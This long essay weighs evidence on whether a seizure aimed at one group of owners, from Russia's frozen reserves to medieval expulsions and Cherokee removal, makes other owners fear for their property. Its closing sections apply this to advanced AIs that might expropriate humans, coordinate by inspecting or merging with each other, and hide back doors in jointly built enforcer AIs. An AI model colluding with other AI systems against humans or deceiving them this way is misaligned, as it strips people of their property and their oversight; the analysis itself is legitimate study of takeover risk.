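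When a state seizes a foreign firm's assets, other firms from the same country do not always learn the same lesson. In 2010 Kazakhstan completed its nationalisation of the assets of Ascom, a private Moldovan oil and gas firm, after Moldova's president had written to Kazakhstan's president urging him to do it. Other Moldovan firms could learn at least as much from this about their own government as about Kazakhstan's.

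### Lenders who may gain from a seizure

When a government seizes a factory, its lenders learn that it is willing to break a promise, but they also see it acquire money that it could use to repay them.

In *Foreign asset expropriation and sovereign bond ratings in the developing world*, Biglaiser, Lee and Yoo (2025) found that Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave significantly lower bond ratings to developing countries that expropriated foreign assets. The study covered up to 59 countries between 1996 and 2016. Direct expropriation, where the government takes over the firm, had a much greater effect than indirect expropriation, where it uses taxes or regulation to reduce the firm's income.

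Biglaiser and colleagues contrast this with earlier research by Wellhausen, which found that the spread on a government's long-term bonds (the extra interest it pays compared with a safe borrower) narrowed after an expropriation. This suggests that lenders thought their money was safer. Wellhausen defined expropriation more broadly, including tax increases and the loss of subsidies if they led investors to take legal action. Wellhausen also looked for an effect after one or six months, while the rating agencies try to look three to five years ahead.

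The difference in definition is a better explanation than the difference in timing. When a government raises taxes on foreign firms, it gains money and lenders learn little new about its honesty, whereas the takeover of a foreign firm is harder to explain away. Timing explains less because the price of a ten-year bond should already reflect any lasting damage. Somebody who buys one today has to consider whether the government will still be paying in year five.

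Ratings are also an imperfect measure of alarm. Standard & Poor's says it counts extreme cases of expropriation and nationalisation when it assesses a country's risk, and both agencies take the rule of law into account, so part of the fall in ratings may show only that the agencies follow their own rules. In 2012, when Argentina took over YPF, an oil company with a Spanish majority owner, both agencies issued a negative outlook and a downgrade soon followed. But Argentina was still fighting some of its creditors over its 2001 default, so it would have been a risky borrower even without the takeover.

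Biglaiser and colleagues attribute some of the fall in ratings to weaker respect for the rule of law and some to a decline in foreign investment. The decline in investment causes an indirect loss of the kind Bentham described, because a poorer country has less to repay lenders with, even if nobody plans to cheat them. The narrower spreads suggest that lenders can also benefit from a seizure, much as group B did in Weingast's game.

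### Whether governments behave as if distrust spreads

In *Sovereign Theft*, Tomz and Wright (2008) looked at what governments do. If Cole and Kehoe are right that a government willing to cheat either its lenders or its direct investors might as well cheat both, governments should default on their debts and expropriate foreign firms at about the same time. Tomz and Wright simulated a government that has both lenders and direct investors. In one version, the reward for honouring both contracts was three times the sum of the rewards for honouring each alone, and defaults and expropriations almost always happened together.

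In data covering 1929 to 2004, defaults were most common in the 1930s and the 1980s, while expropriations peaked in the 1970s.

Over the whole period, however, the same countries tended to do both. Counting the countries that Tomz and Wright list gives this result:

| | Never expropriated | Expropriated at least once | Share that expropriated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never defaulted | 53 | 14 | 21% |
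| Defaulted at least once | 35 | 60 | 63% |

They calculate that a relationship this strong would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times. But some countries in the table had much less time than others to acquire a bad record. A dozen of the 53 with a clean record, including Estonia and Slovakia, became independent or took their present form only between 1990 and 1993, while Peru and Mexico had the full 75 years. This difference probably makes the relationship look stronger than it is.

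The definition of expropriation also matters. Tomz and Wright count forced sales and forced changes to contracts, even if the government paid compensation. They look only at countries where Americans held direct investments, and they list the Soviet Union as never having expropriated, presumably because the Bolsheviks had seized most of what they could before 1929.

The separate waves can also be explained without giving up the idea of a general reputation. Developing countries relied more on direct investment in the 1970s and more on loans in the 1980s, so governments may have taken whatever was there. Governments are also tempted to default and to expropriate at different times. Suppose a government must pay its lenders 10 every year, and a foreign-owned mine sends 2 abroad in a bad year and 20 in a good one. The debt hurts most in the bad year, when the government is short of money, and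 the mine is most tempting in the good year. In Tomz and Wright's models, a government that doesn't mind risk very much will default in hard times and expropriate in good ones.

*Sovereign defaults and expropriations* (Eden, Kraay and Qian, 2012) found similar results for developing countries since the 1970s. Defaults and expropriations tended to occur in the same countries in the long run, but they were uncorrelated in the short run. The paper also found little evidence that countries that had recently defaulted were more likely to expropriate, or that countries that had recently expropriated were more likely to default. Expropriation was strongly persistent, so a country that had seized foreign firms was likely to seize more.

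For a foreign investor, the seizure of another firm's property is a serious warning, and a default is a weaker one. The long-run pattern does not show that either event causes the other. A country with weak courts and desperate politicians may eventually do both, and an investor who becomes alarmed after the first is learning about a danger that already existed. The precedent argument requires the seizure itself to increase the danger. If it did, we would expect seizures to recur in the same countries, but we would also expect this if some governments were simply more prone to taking property.

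### Chrysler's lenders and its union

Rich countries with strong courts have had fewer cases, but many American investors took one seriously, the 2009 bankruptcy of the carmaker Chrysler. Bankruptcy law normally requires a company to repay its secured lenders, who have a claim on particular assets, before unsecured creditors receive anything. Critics said that the US government, which was paying for the rescue, had put the car workers' union ahead of the secured lenders. One participant described it as giving the assets of retired Indiana policemen to retired Michigan car workers.

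The World Bank's *The Chrysler Effect* reports that the investor Warren Buffett warned of "a whole lot of consequences" for lending if a secured position no longer meant anything. A hedge fund manager, George Schultze, thought lenders would avoid companies with large obligations to their workers or charge them much more. If he was right, the bonds of other companies with strong unions should have fallen.

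Anginer and Warburton (2014), in *The Chrysler effect*, found no negative reaction in the bonds of highly unionised companies around the key dates in the case. They rejected the claim that investors saw it as a precedent. In an earlier post for the World Bank, Anginer had reported that bondholders of unionised firms reacted positively and earned more over the period than bondholders of other firms. He inferred that investors now expected the government to support companies with unions.

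Blaylock, Edwards and Stanfield (2015), in *The Role of Government in the Labor–Creditor Relationship*, found the opposite. Firms in more unionised industries had lower abnormal bond returns and higher abnormal yields around the events, so borrowing became more expensive for them. The effect was stronger for firms closer to financial distress, and it also appeared where workers had more bargaining power or the firm had larger pension liabilities. An earlier version, *Creditor Rights and Government Intervention* (2012), found higher borrowing costs on several measures, including the interest on new loans and the price of insurance against default.

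Some of the disagreement may arise because one paper measured exposure by company and the other by industry. Both could also be partly right, because bondholders learned two things from the Chrysler case. The government might rescue a company like theirs, but if the company went bankrupt anyway, its workers might be paid before them.

Suppose a fairly healthy company has a 10% chance of bankruptcy, and its bondholders would lose 40% of their money if it went bankrupt. Their expected loss is 4%. After the Chrysler bankruptcy, they think the chance has fallen to 6% because the government might step in, but that they would lose 60%. Their expected loss is now 3.6%, so the bonds rise in price even though the bondholders' legal position is worse. At a company close to failure, the chance of bankruptcy might fall only from 50% to 45%. With the same increase in losses from 40% to 60%, the expected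 loss rises from 20% to 27%, and the bonds fall in price.

This would fit the finding that the damage was greatest at firms near financial distress. It also means that Anginer and Warburton can rule out a net loss for the average bondholder they studied, but they can't rule out that a precedent effect existed and hope of a bailout outweighed it. The financial crisis was also moving bond prices sharply in 2009, which makes any small effect harder to find.

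Neither team's main comparison tests Buffett's broader worry that secured lending in general would become less safe. Both teams compared unionised firms with other firms because the effect should have been largest at the unionised ones. That comparison would not show whether lenders to every company had become slightly more nervous.

### Russia's central bank reserves

The largest current case concerns a government's property. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western countries froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Most of this money, an estimated €180 billion to €204 billion, is at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for financial institutions.

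A freeze prevents an owner from using an asset, while confiscation ends the ownership. As of early December 2026, the European Union had frozen the Russian reserves indefinitely but had not confiscated them. Until December 2025, all member states had to agree every six months to renew the freeze, so Hungary or Slovakia could veto it. On 12 December 2025, the EU adopted a regulation that keeps the reserves blocked until a qualified majority of member states votes to release them (Kyiv Independent, *Battle over Russia's frozen assets reaches EU's General Court*, 2026). The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) noted that this regulation has a different legal basis from the sanctions and would continue if they lapsed.

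The regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, describes the ban as temporary but gives no end date. The Insider's *Russia's central bank files lawsuit in Luxembourg* (2026) quotes a passage under which the freeze is to last as long as giving Russia resources for its war would threaten to cause serious economic difficulties in the EU. Stefano Grassi, a European Commission official, told the European Parliament in November that the money would remain frozen until Russia had ended the war, paid compensation and stopped posing such threats.

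The Bank of Russia is challenging the EU regulation that froze its assets indefinitely. It argues before the EU's General Court that the EU has violated its property rights, its access to justice and the immunity that protects a state's assets from foreign courts, and that the regulation needed unanimous approval, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU's Indefinite Asset Freeze in European Court* (2026). The case was still at an early stage in October, when the court allowed 12 member states, the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief to take part, according to *Суд ЕС расширил число сторон в деле о заморозке активов ЦБ России* (2026) by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ. In a separate case in May, a Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay the Bank of Russia 18.2 trillion roubles (about $225 billion), as Soha's *Uỷ ban châu Âu tiết lộ số tiền thu về* (2026)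 reported.

### How far a freeze differs from a confiscation

The longer a freeze lasts, the closer the owner's loss comes to the loss from confiscation. If an owner will get an asset back after T years, but none of the income it earns in the meantime, the asset is worth e^(−rT) of its normal value, where r is the interest rate. At 4% interest, a five-year freeze costs the owner 18% of the value and a twenty-year freeze costs 55%. An owner who expects the freeze to be permanent has lost as much as in a confiscation.

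The EU already takes most of the income from Russia's frozen assets. Euroclear invests the cash they generate, and since July 2024 it has passed €8 billion of the proceeds to the EU to support Ukraine, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues* (2026). The Commission says that this money does not belong to Russia. Soha, citing the Russian news agency TASS, quotes a Belgian legal source who compared this to telling a bank's customer that the interest on his deposit isn't his. If that comparison is fair, the EU has begun to expropriate the income, though not the principal.

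Other central banks have therefore known since 2022 that they could lose the use of their reserves, and since 2024 that they could lose some of the income. Confiscation would be another warning, but some of the alarm may already have passed.

### The warnings, and what other owners have done

Euroclear has repeatedly made the precedent argument. Its managing director, Edwin De Pauw, told a European Parliament hearing on 19 November 2026 that market participants had raised questions about Europe's commitment to the rule of law and its protection of assets. He warned that frightening them could "raise the cost of attracting capital to Europe", according to the Kyiv Independent's *'No viable suggestions' on Russian assets yet, Belgium's Euroclear tells European Parliament* (2026). A year earlier, Belgium's prime minister, Bart De Wever, had opposed using the Russian assets because of the legal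 risk and the danger to financial stability.

Euroclear and Belgium both have other reasons to object. Euroclear would still owe the money to the Bank of Russia if somebody took the assets, and its chief executive, Valérie Urbain, said in November that moving the assets without the matching debts would bankrupt the company, according to Camer.be's *Avoirs russes* (2026). Belgium fears that it would have to pay if Russia won a claim. Their warnings are therefore not independent evidence that other owners are alarmed, though they may be sincere and correct.

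Euroclear's results give little sign of an exodus. In October 2026 it reported record business income, more than four years after the freeze began and ten months after it became indefinite. The sanctions and Russia's countermeasures had cost it €27 million in lost business income that year and another €233 million in direct costs, including €162 million set aside for claims in Russian courts. Business income is a rough indicator at best. Euroclear holds assets worth about €46 trillion, according to Fakti.bg's *"Euroclear": Russian assets affect confidence in the EU* (2026), so a few nervous central banks could leave without much effect on its income.

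A better test would compare central banks whose governments might one day face sanctions with those whose governments almost certainly won't. If owners judge the freeze as investors judged Yukos, the first group should move out of euros while the second stays. Total reserves would be weaker evidence, because a central bank may also change its holdings because of interest rates or trade. Even a good test of the freeze couldn't establish how owners would react to confiscation.

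The precedent effect could be large enough to matter but too small to detect. If the EU confiscated €200 billion, that sum would be worth €8 billion a year at 4% interest. If investors responded by demanding a higher return on assets worth €46 trillion, an increase of less than 0.02 percentage points would cost borrowers the same amount. Bond yields often move by more than that in a day, so nobody could be sure whether the increase had happened. This calculation favours Euroclear's side, since many of the borrowers are outside the EU and most owners have no reason to expect the same treatment as Russia. If the increase applied to only a tenth of the assets, it would have to be nearly 0.2 percentage points to cost borrowers as much, and would be easier to detect.

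### Losses from retaliation

Some owners whom the EU had not targeted have already suffered losses, but for a different reason. In 2024 Russia's securities depository took $3 billion from accounts that European investors held in Russia and used it to compensate Russians whose assets the EU had frozen. In January 2026 Russia expropriated €2.1 billion from Austria's Raiffeisen Bank and awarded it to a company with ties to the sanctioned oligarch Oleg Deripaska. The Kyiv Independent's *The EU loophole Russia is using to free its oligarchs from sanctions* (2026) describes both cases and reports that Euroclear later repaid its customers from sanctioned Russian accounts.

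These owners faced a higher risk because of what the EU had done to somebody else. But Russia took their property in retaliation, which could have happened even if nobody trusted the EU any less. This isn't one of the four channels in the precedent argument. The risk also depends on the victim being able to retaliate, and most expropriated groups, unlike Russia, can't.

Retaliation makes it harder to interpret the EU's restraint. The EU has needed money for Ukraine and has had Russian assets within reach, but in December 2025 its leaders chose to borrow €90 billion instead. In August 2026 a group of foreign ministers revived the idea of using the assets, but accepted in their letter that no member state should bear undue financial risk (Blackburn, 2026, *EU foreign ministers renew prospect of Russian asset seizure*). The Commission then proposed to borrow another €45 billion. Senior officials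 told the Kyiv Independent that using the Russian assets would be at the bottom of their list of options.

EU leaders could not agree even on the loan at a summit that ended on 27 November, although 24 of the 27 member states supported it, according to The Straits Times' *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall* (2026). They planned to return to the question in mid-December. Governments would rather argue over who should borrow than confiscate an enemy's reserves, which suggests that they expect confiscation to harm them. They may fear setting a precedent, but they would make the same choice if they feared losing in court or what Russia would take in return.

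## Historical seizures aimed at one group, and whether they spread

It is too early to know where the freeze on Russia's reserves will lead, but historians know what the people behind older seizures did next. Three things matter in each case: whether a clear line separated the victims' group from other owners, whether that line later moved, and whether owners outside it were harmed. Harm to outsiders is a separate matter from the wrong done to the victims, because a seizure can ruin or kill the people it targets and leave everyone else's property as safe as before.

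### Lenders to medieval kings

Medieval kings often robbed the people who lent them money. Veitch (1986), in *Repudiations and Confiscations by the Medieval State*, complained that historians had explained this by looking at the kings and had ignored the victims' motives. He used self-enforcing agreements to explain why anybody would deal with such a ruler. Each side keeps such an agreement only while it gains more from keeping it than from ending it, and an injured party can do nothing except end it.

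Barzel (1992), in *Confiscation by the Ruler*, thought Veitch had missed a difficulty, because lenders who can see that the king will eventually cheat them should never start lending. To solve this, Barzel argued that the king must have an income that stops if he robs them. In England, that income came from taxing the profits of Jewish lenders. The Church forbade Christians to charge each other interest, so Jews did much of the lending, and the king barred them from almost every other kind of business with Christians. One estimate puts the tax at about £3,000 a year in the later twelfth century, or a seventh of royal revenue, although that fraction is probably too high.

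Suppose the lenders have 100 out on loan at 43%, the usual rate, and need to keep 13 a year to stay in business. The king can tax away the other 30. If he can earn only 20 a year by seizing the 100 and using it himself, he will leave it alone. But if new competitors push the interest rate down to 25%, he can tax at most 12, so he gains by seizing the capital.

The competitors were Italians, who began lending in England in 1223 and were prominent by the middle of the century. In 1239 Henry III demanded a third of all the Jews' movable goods, and their fortunes declined over the next twenty years and never recovered. Edward I expelled them in 1290. The timing fits Barzel's theory, though he admits his evidence is "rather spotty".

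Jews were set apart very clearly, since they had to wear distinctive marks and could live only in certain places. A Jew who converted to Christianity still lost his property to the king and could no longer charge interest.

Italian lenders evidently did not feel threatened, and Barzel could not work out why. They may have thought that the king needed them. If so, they were right only for a while. The danger reached Christian lenders in 1294, four years after the expulsion, when Edward seized the assets of his own Italian bankers, the Riccardi of Lucca, after they could not finance his war with France. New lenders still kept arriving. The Frescobaldi of Florence took over much of the royal lending, and in 1311 the barons had the Frescobaldi's goods seized.

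In France, seizures reached other groups faster. Philip IV expelled the Jews and took their property in 1306, and the following year he arrested the Templars, a Christian military order that had become a major lender. In 1311 he expelled the Lombards, as people called Italian moneylenders. A Christian lender who thought in 1306 that his religion protected him would soon have been proved wrong. But this doesn't prove that the 1306 seizure caused the later actions. Philip was short of money throughout, and in 1291 he had already arrested Italian merchants and made them pay for their release.

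Church law is better evidence of a precedent effect. In Stanford University's *Stanford historian explores how expulsions became widespread in medieval Europe* (2023), Rowan Dorin explains that rulers in Latin Christendom very rarely expelled whole groups before the twelfth century. The papacy then wrote expulsion into canon law as a punishment for usury. This spread the idea to places where nobody had expelled a group or even worried about usury, which a king's shortage of money cannot explain. Dorin believes that the spread of the idea also helped make other mass expulsions seem normal.

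However, the danger mostly moved between groups of lenders. Louis IX of France at first let Lombards settle throughout his kingdom while he threatened Jewish lenders with expulsion. Later he expelled the Lombards and quietly dropped the threat against the Jews. A French landowner who lent nothing had little reason to fear for his land, although he might have had more trouble getting a loan.

### The English monasteries

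In 1536 Parliament closed the English monasteries with incomes below £200 a year. The same Act praised the larger houses for their good religious conduct. Yet by 1540 none of the larger houses was left, according to Building History's *The Reformation*.

The Crown turned next to the chantries, which were endowments to pay for masses for the dead. Parliament dissolved them in 1547, partly because Protestants considered such prayers superstitious and partly to pay for wars against France and Scotland. The traditional count is 2,374 chantries, 90 colleges and 110 almshouses, which is almost certainly too low according to Christian History Institute's *Destroying the Monasteries*. Parliament also dissolved religious guilds, so the losers now included lay people who had paid into a guild for their own funerals and masses.

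Some people outside the monasteries had expected the seizures to spread. In the autumn of 1536 much of northern England rebelled, and rumours spread that the king would take the silver plate from parish churches. Royal commissioners did collect most of the parish plate, but not until 1552 and 1553. Historians disagree about how far the rebels cared about the monasteries and how far about taxes and rents.

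The seizures did not spread to lay estates. Henry VIII had sold much of the monks' land, and the buyers included many of the gentlemen who sat in Parliament. When Mary I restored the Catholic Church, she could not get its land back. The pope's representative agreed in 1554 that the new owners could keep what they had bought, and Parliament confirmed this. The Dissolution had therefore given a powerful group of lay owners a reason to defend each other's titles, even against a queen who thought the seizure was a sin.

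The long-run economic effects also look good. Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2021), in *The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries*, point out that monastic land was relatively free of the feudal tenures that survived elsewhere until the twentieth century, but monks could not sell it. Once it was on the market, owners could use it more commercially. Parishes affected by the Dissolution later had more gentry, more agricultural innovation, higher yields and eventually more industry.

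This makes it hard to argue that a seizure confined to one group must damage the economy. But Heldring and colleagues compared parishes with each other, so their method, like studies of abnormal share returns, would not detect alarm that affected every owner in England equally. And the benefit came from making the land saleable, which Henry could have done by buying it from the monks at a fair price.

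### American slavery

Slavery is the hardest American case for the precedent argument. Enslavers took people's labour, their children and any legal right to own property, while white Americans enjoyed some of the most secure property in the world. Mittal and Weingast describe the US Constitution as self-enforcing except on slavery, an exception that covered nearly four million people by 1860.

Colonial lawmakers had worked to make the line permanent. Virginia's assembly decided in 1662 that a child would inherit the mother's status as slave or free. In 1667 it added that baptism did not free a slave. This removed a way out of the group, much as English kings had done by taking the property of Jewish converts. A line set by birth is very reassuring to the people it protects, because nothing they do can make them lose that protection.

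Abraham Lincoln doubted that a line drawn between groups would protect the people who drew it. In a private note from the 1850s, he imagined a slaveholder who claims that people with lighter skin may enslave people with darker skin. Lincoln warned that, by this rule, the slaveholder could be enslaved by "the first man you meet, with a fairer skin than your own". If the slaveholder appealed to intelligence instead, anyone cleverer could enslave him.

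The argument is logically hard to fault, but its prediction was wrong. Nobody enslaved white Americans for being slightly darker or less intelligent than their neighbours. Slavery did, however, threaten free Black people. Under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, a Black person in the North who was claimed as a runaway had no right to a jury or to testify. The official who decided the case earned $10 for sending the person south and $5 for releasing them. In 1859 Arkansas ordered its free Black residents to leave the state or face enslavement.

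Slavery did harm white Americans in other ways. Southern officials stopped antislavery literature in the mail, and the Civil War killed at least 620,000 soldiers. But these harms came from the political conflict over slavery, not from white owners losing confidence in their own titles. Planters could borrow against the people they enslaved as easily as against their land.

### Cherokee removal

Assadi uses the expulsion of the Cherokees from Georgia in the 1830s as an example of a seizure that hurt the United States, which carried it out. On his account, President Thomas Jefferson wanted to teach Native Americans modern farming so that they would need perhaps a tenth of their land and the United States could acquire the rest. Many Cherokees did adopt American farming, and they set up a government modelled on the American one. Andrew Jackson then abandoned the policy and drove them out. Assadi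 argues on guive that this made it much harder for other tribes to take American offers seriously, which made the wars in the West worse.

Jefferson and Jackson differed less than this suggests. Assadi himself told AXRP that Jefferson had in mind a "semi-coerced sale". In a February 1803 letter to the territorial governor William Henry Harrison, Jefferson hoped that influential Native Americans would run up debts at government trading posts and have to give up land to pay them. If any tribe went to war, he wrote, seizing its whole country and driving it across the Mississippi would be "an example to others". Jefferson expected a seizure to make other tribes give way, whereas Assadi thinks the Cherokee seizure had the opposite effect. Western tribes also had reason for distrust long before Jackson.

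Removal led to one expensive war. The Seminoles in Florida refused to leave, and the United States spent at least $30 million and lost about 1,500 servicemen fighting them from 1835 to 1842. By comparison, the government had offered the Cherokees $5 million for all their land in the East. But the Seminoles were resisting their own removal under the same policy, and would have had reason to fight even if the Cherokees had kept their land. The war is therefore evidence that victims fight back, but it doesn't show that bystanders learned to distrust the government.

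Assadi's claim about the western tribes is plausible, but the history does not establish it. He said that they would no longer do business with the United States, yet many went on signing treaties until Congress ended the practice in 1871. The Lakota signed one in 1868 that guaranteed them the Black Hills, and went to war in 1876 after prospectors found gold there and the government tried to take the land back. That broken treaty is enough to explain their distrust, whether or not the Cherokees' experience also influenced them. To tell whether the removals made other tribes more distrustful, a historian would have to compare tribes that knew about them with similar tribes that didn't. Assadi, who says he is no expert on this period, offers no such comparison.

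Even if he is right, the distrust spread among other Native nations, which belonged to the same targeted group as the Cherokees. Georgia gave Cherokee farms to white Georgians by lottery, and there is little sign that the winners worried about their titles. One white man who did suffer was Samuel Worcester, a missionary who lived among the Cherokees and supported their cause. Georgia sentenced him to four years' hard labour for staying there without a licence, and kept him in prison for months after the Supreme Court ruled in his favour in 1832.

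After the removal, the people most at risk of another seizure were the Cherokees themselves. The United States had promised them their new land in the West forever. In the 1890s Congress divided that land into individual plots against their will, and much of it soon passed to white owners.

Filan asked Assadi whether taking part of a weaker group's property is sometimes rational. Assadi agreed that Jefferson's approach had been economically rational, though he did not call it just. He also thought humans who fought a war with AIs might end up like the Cherokees, who got less than they were supposed to but still got something. His argument is therefore mainly about total expropriation, which he considers much rarer.

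### How rare total expropriation is

Assadi cites several conquests to support this. The Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and the city of Tlaxcala, in Mexico, kept some of its land. The rulers of Hyderabad kept their titles and estates throughout British rule in India and lost them only in 1948. When the Mongols conquered northern China, some wanted to kill the inhabitants and turn the country into pasture, but an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax the inhabitants instead.

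These examples are broadly correct, though Assadi attributes the last story to *The Secret History of the Mongols* when it comes from Yelü Chucai's biography in the official Chinese history of the Yuan dynasty. According to the biography, Yelü promised the khan half a million ounces of silver a year, besides silk and grain. The Mongols made Barzel's calculation on a much larger scale, sparing the Chinese because living taxpayers were worth more than pasture. Assadi gives a similar reason for the treatment of the Aztec royals, who made Mexico easier to govern. In both cases, the conquered people's usefulness was enough to protect them without any fear of a precedent, so this kind of restraint would not protect humans whose work was worth nothing.

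Conquerors have also been much harder on landlords than on workers. By 1086, twenty years after the Norman Conquest, English owners held less than a tenth of the land in England. In Ireland, Catholics owned about 60% of the land in 1641 and about 14% in 1703, after two rounds of war and confiscation. Most peasants in both countries stayed where they were and paid rent to new landlords. Assadi can fairly say that neither was a total expropriation. But in the future he describes, humans own property and do no work, so they resemble the landlords more than the peasants.

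Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case of total expropriation that served the takers' interests. The sea cut its people off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and they had lost many of their technologies by the time British colonists arrived. Assadi says negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. The colonists killed most of them in scattered fighting and sent the survivors to an island, where most died.

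The outline is right, but the claim about negotiation is too strong. From 1830 a government agent, George Augustus Robinson, travelled around Tasmania with Aboriginal companions and persuaded most of the remaining groups to stop fighting, partly with promises that the government did not keep. The governor, George Arthur, later regretted that the British had made no treaty at the start. The British made no treaties on the Australian mainland either, and when a private settler made one near what is now Melbourne in 1835, the governor of New South Wales declared it void. Tasmania stands out more for how few of its Aboriginal people survived than for how completely they lost their land.

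The fighting killed more than 200 colonists, a serious loss for a small colony. But I know of no sign that colonists' titles became less secure because the Aboriginal Tasmanians had lost everything.

 Settlers went on buying and selling land there with no apparent fear that they might be next.

### Germany under the Nazis

Martin Niemöller had relied on a distinction between Christians and Jews, but the regime redrew it when it began to treat Christians of Jewish descent as Jews. The Nuremberg Laws of 1935 made this general by counting anyone with three or more Jewish grandparents as a Jew, whatever their own religion. Baptism therefore did not exempt people in Germany, just as it had not freed enslaved people in Virginia.

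The Nazi regime took property from several groups in turn. It seized the trade unions' buildings and funds in May 1933, and the Communists' and Social Democrats' assets soon afterwards. Jewish owners had faced boycotts and forced sales from the start, but systematic confiscation came later. In 1938 the government made Jews register their wealth and then imposed a collective levy of a billion marks. From November 1941 it took everything deported Jews left behind.

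One seizure did not necessarily lead to the next, although the sequence resembles Niemöller's warning. The Nazis had declared their hostility to Jews and Marxists long before they took power, and attacked both as soon as they could. Assadi attributes the Holocaust to an irrational ideology and says that this isn't the usual worry about AI. If so, he can't rely heavily on Niemöller, because seizures that spread for ideological reasons are little evidence of what self-interested takers would do.

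Most non-Jewish business owners kept their property as long as they cooperated. Fritz Thyssen, a steel magnate who had helped finance the Nazis, lost his when he opposed the war and fled in 1939. Niemöller spent 1937 to 1945 in prison and concentration camps for defying the regime. Their cases show how unsafe it is to rely on protection that depends on loyalty, but a German who cared only about his own factory would have concluded that he should keep quiet.

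Some people outside the targeted group also lost money. The economists Kilian Huber, Volker Lindenthal and Fabian Waldinger found that large German companies that lost their Jewish managers suffered lasting falls in share prices, dividends and profitability. The total loss in market value was about 1.8% of Germany's national income, and other shareholders bore much of it. The companies did worse because they had lost capable managers, not because the seizures set a precedent. The harm would have been much smaller if the victims had contributed nothing to the companies. But many Germans gained by buying Jewish firms, homes and furniture cheaply.

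### War Communism as a contrast

Under War Communism, from 1918 to 1921, the Bolsheviks put almost every property owner at risk, not just one group. They nationalised industry, took grain from the peasants and banned private trade. Assadi told AXRP that, besides the fall in industrial output, urban wages fell by about two-thirds, the grain harvest by 40% and the population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60%.

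His figure of 80% for industry fits large factories, but small workshops held up better, and industry as a whole fell by about 70%. Russia was also coming out of a world war and fighting a civil war, which would have ruined much of its industry under any property system. Peasants who expected the state to take their surplus still had a reason to sow less, but that is an effect of insecurity for everyone rather than of a seizure aimed at one group.

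In 1921 Lenin replaced grain requisitions with a fixed tax and let peasants sell what was left. Farm output was back near its pre-war level within about five years, helped by the return of peace. The landlords whose estates the peasants had divided up in 1917 and 1918 got nothing back, and the state kept the large factories. Peasants apparently needed to believe their own harvest was safe, and could believe it even while other people's property stayed confiscated.

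The peasants who had gained from the first seizure became the victims of another about twelve years later. From 1929 Stalin forced them into collective farms and took their land and animals, starting with the richer peasants, whom he called kulaks. This case fits the precedent argument's warning to beneficiaries better than any other here, though the Bolsheviks had always intended to end private farming.

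### The seizures that never happened

These cases may understate the precedent effect, because rulers choose which seizures to carry out. If they can tell which ones would frighten other owners, they will avoid those and go ahead with the rest. Suppose rulers consider 100 seizures, of which 40 would spread alarm. They drop 36 of the 40 for that reason and carry out the other 64. A historian studying the 64 that happened would find that only 4, or about 6%, had spread alarm, although 40% of the seizures the rulers considered would have done so.

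Lists of seizures aimed at one group leave out those that spread to most owners, because historians call those revolutions.

One way around this is to look at seizures that were proposed but blocked. In 1867 the Pennsylvania congressman Thaddeus Stevens wanted to confiscate the estates of rich Southern rebels and give 40 acres to each freed family. The *New York Times* objected that this struck at the root of all property rights, and added, "It concerns Massachusetts quite as much as Mississippi." Congress did not adopt the plan. Britain had faced a similar choice in 1833, when it abolished slavery in most of its empire. Slave owners argued that taking their property without payment would endanger every other kind of property, and Parliament gave them £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending.

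People used the precedent argument in both of these decisions, and their side won, but it is hard to tell how much the argument contributed. Many members of Parliament owned slaves or had relatives who did, and most Northern Republicans thought Stevens too radical for several reasons. A blocked seizure also shows only that politicians feared the alarm would spread to other owners, and they could have been mistaken.

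One test of that fear came in 1865, when the United States abolished slavery without compensating the owners, who had valued the people they enslaved at roughly $3 billion. By the definition used here, this was one of the largest expropriations in history, even though it ended a far greater wrong. Northern investors do not seem to have concluded that their own assets were next. The country's railway network grew from about 35,000 miles in 1865 to 93,000 in 1880. Investors may have seen property in human beings as a special case, and Congress's refusal to take the planters' land may have helped to reassure them.

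In 1833 and 1867 the precedent argument protected people whose property resembled the lawmakers' own. Neither government paid the freed people for their stolen labour, and nobody in power seems to have feared that this would put other owners at risk.

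## Which of the four channels would work among advanced AIs

Like the lawmakers of 1833 and 1867, advanced AIs would have a selfish reason to defend other owners' property if their own security depended on the same promises, reputations and rules. But AIs may have ways of trusting each other that humans can't share. The better those work, the less AIs would learn about their own risk from a seizure of human property.

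### Promises that AIs could check

A seizure destroys credibility only where owners depend on promises they can't verify. On If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest several ways AIs could avoid depending on such promises. Two AIs might inspect each other's minds to see whether either plans to steal. If their minds are too hard to read, they might redesign themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy. They could also oversee the building of a third AI that both trust to represent their joint interests.

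AIs could go further and merge. One with 60% of the resources and another with 40% might build a single successor that weighted their goals 60/40, or they might find a way to fuse their minds directly. Neither could then rob the other, because neither would own anything separately.

Humans could not join such agreements. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that if AIs offered to build a new AI that everyone could trust, humans would lack the skill to propose a safe design or to tell an honest proposal from one meant to cheat them. AIs could therefore have excellent reasons to trust each other that did not involve humans, so robbing humans would not weaken those reasons.

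Assadi doubts that these methods would work that well. He argues that neural networks are opaque even to themselves and resemble brains more than formally verified software. The parties to an agreement could

design an AI together to enforce it, which he calls a "treaty bot", but one party might hide a back door in it during construction, and a less sophisticated party might be unable to find it.

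He also draws on bargaining theory, in which even fully rational parties can fail to agree when each has private information it can't reveal without losing an advantage. Inspection could make this problem worse, because an AI that hands over its complete weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, might reveal the lowest price it would accept and would let a rival run a copy of it.

These limits matter most between unequal AIs. In Assadi's example of three kinds of AI, the strongest could probably check the weakest, but the weakest might not be able to check the strongest. Much like humans, the weakest would then have to rely on the word of someone whose mind they can't read. Inspection also shows only what an AI is like now, while an AI that fears becoming obsolete is mostly worried about systems nobody has built yet. The credibility channel could therefore still work between strong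 and weak AIs, and between present and future ones, even if equals could do without it.

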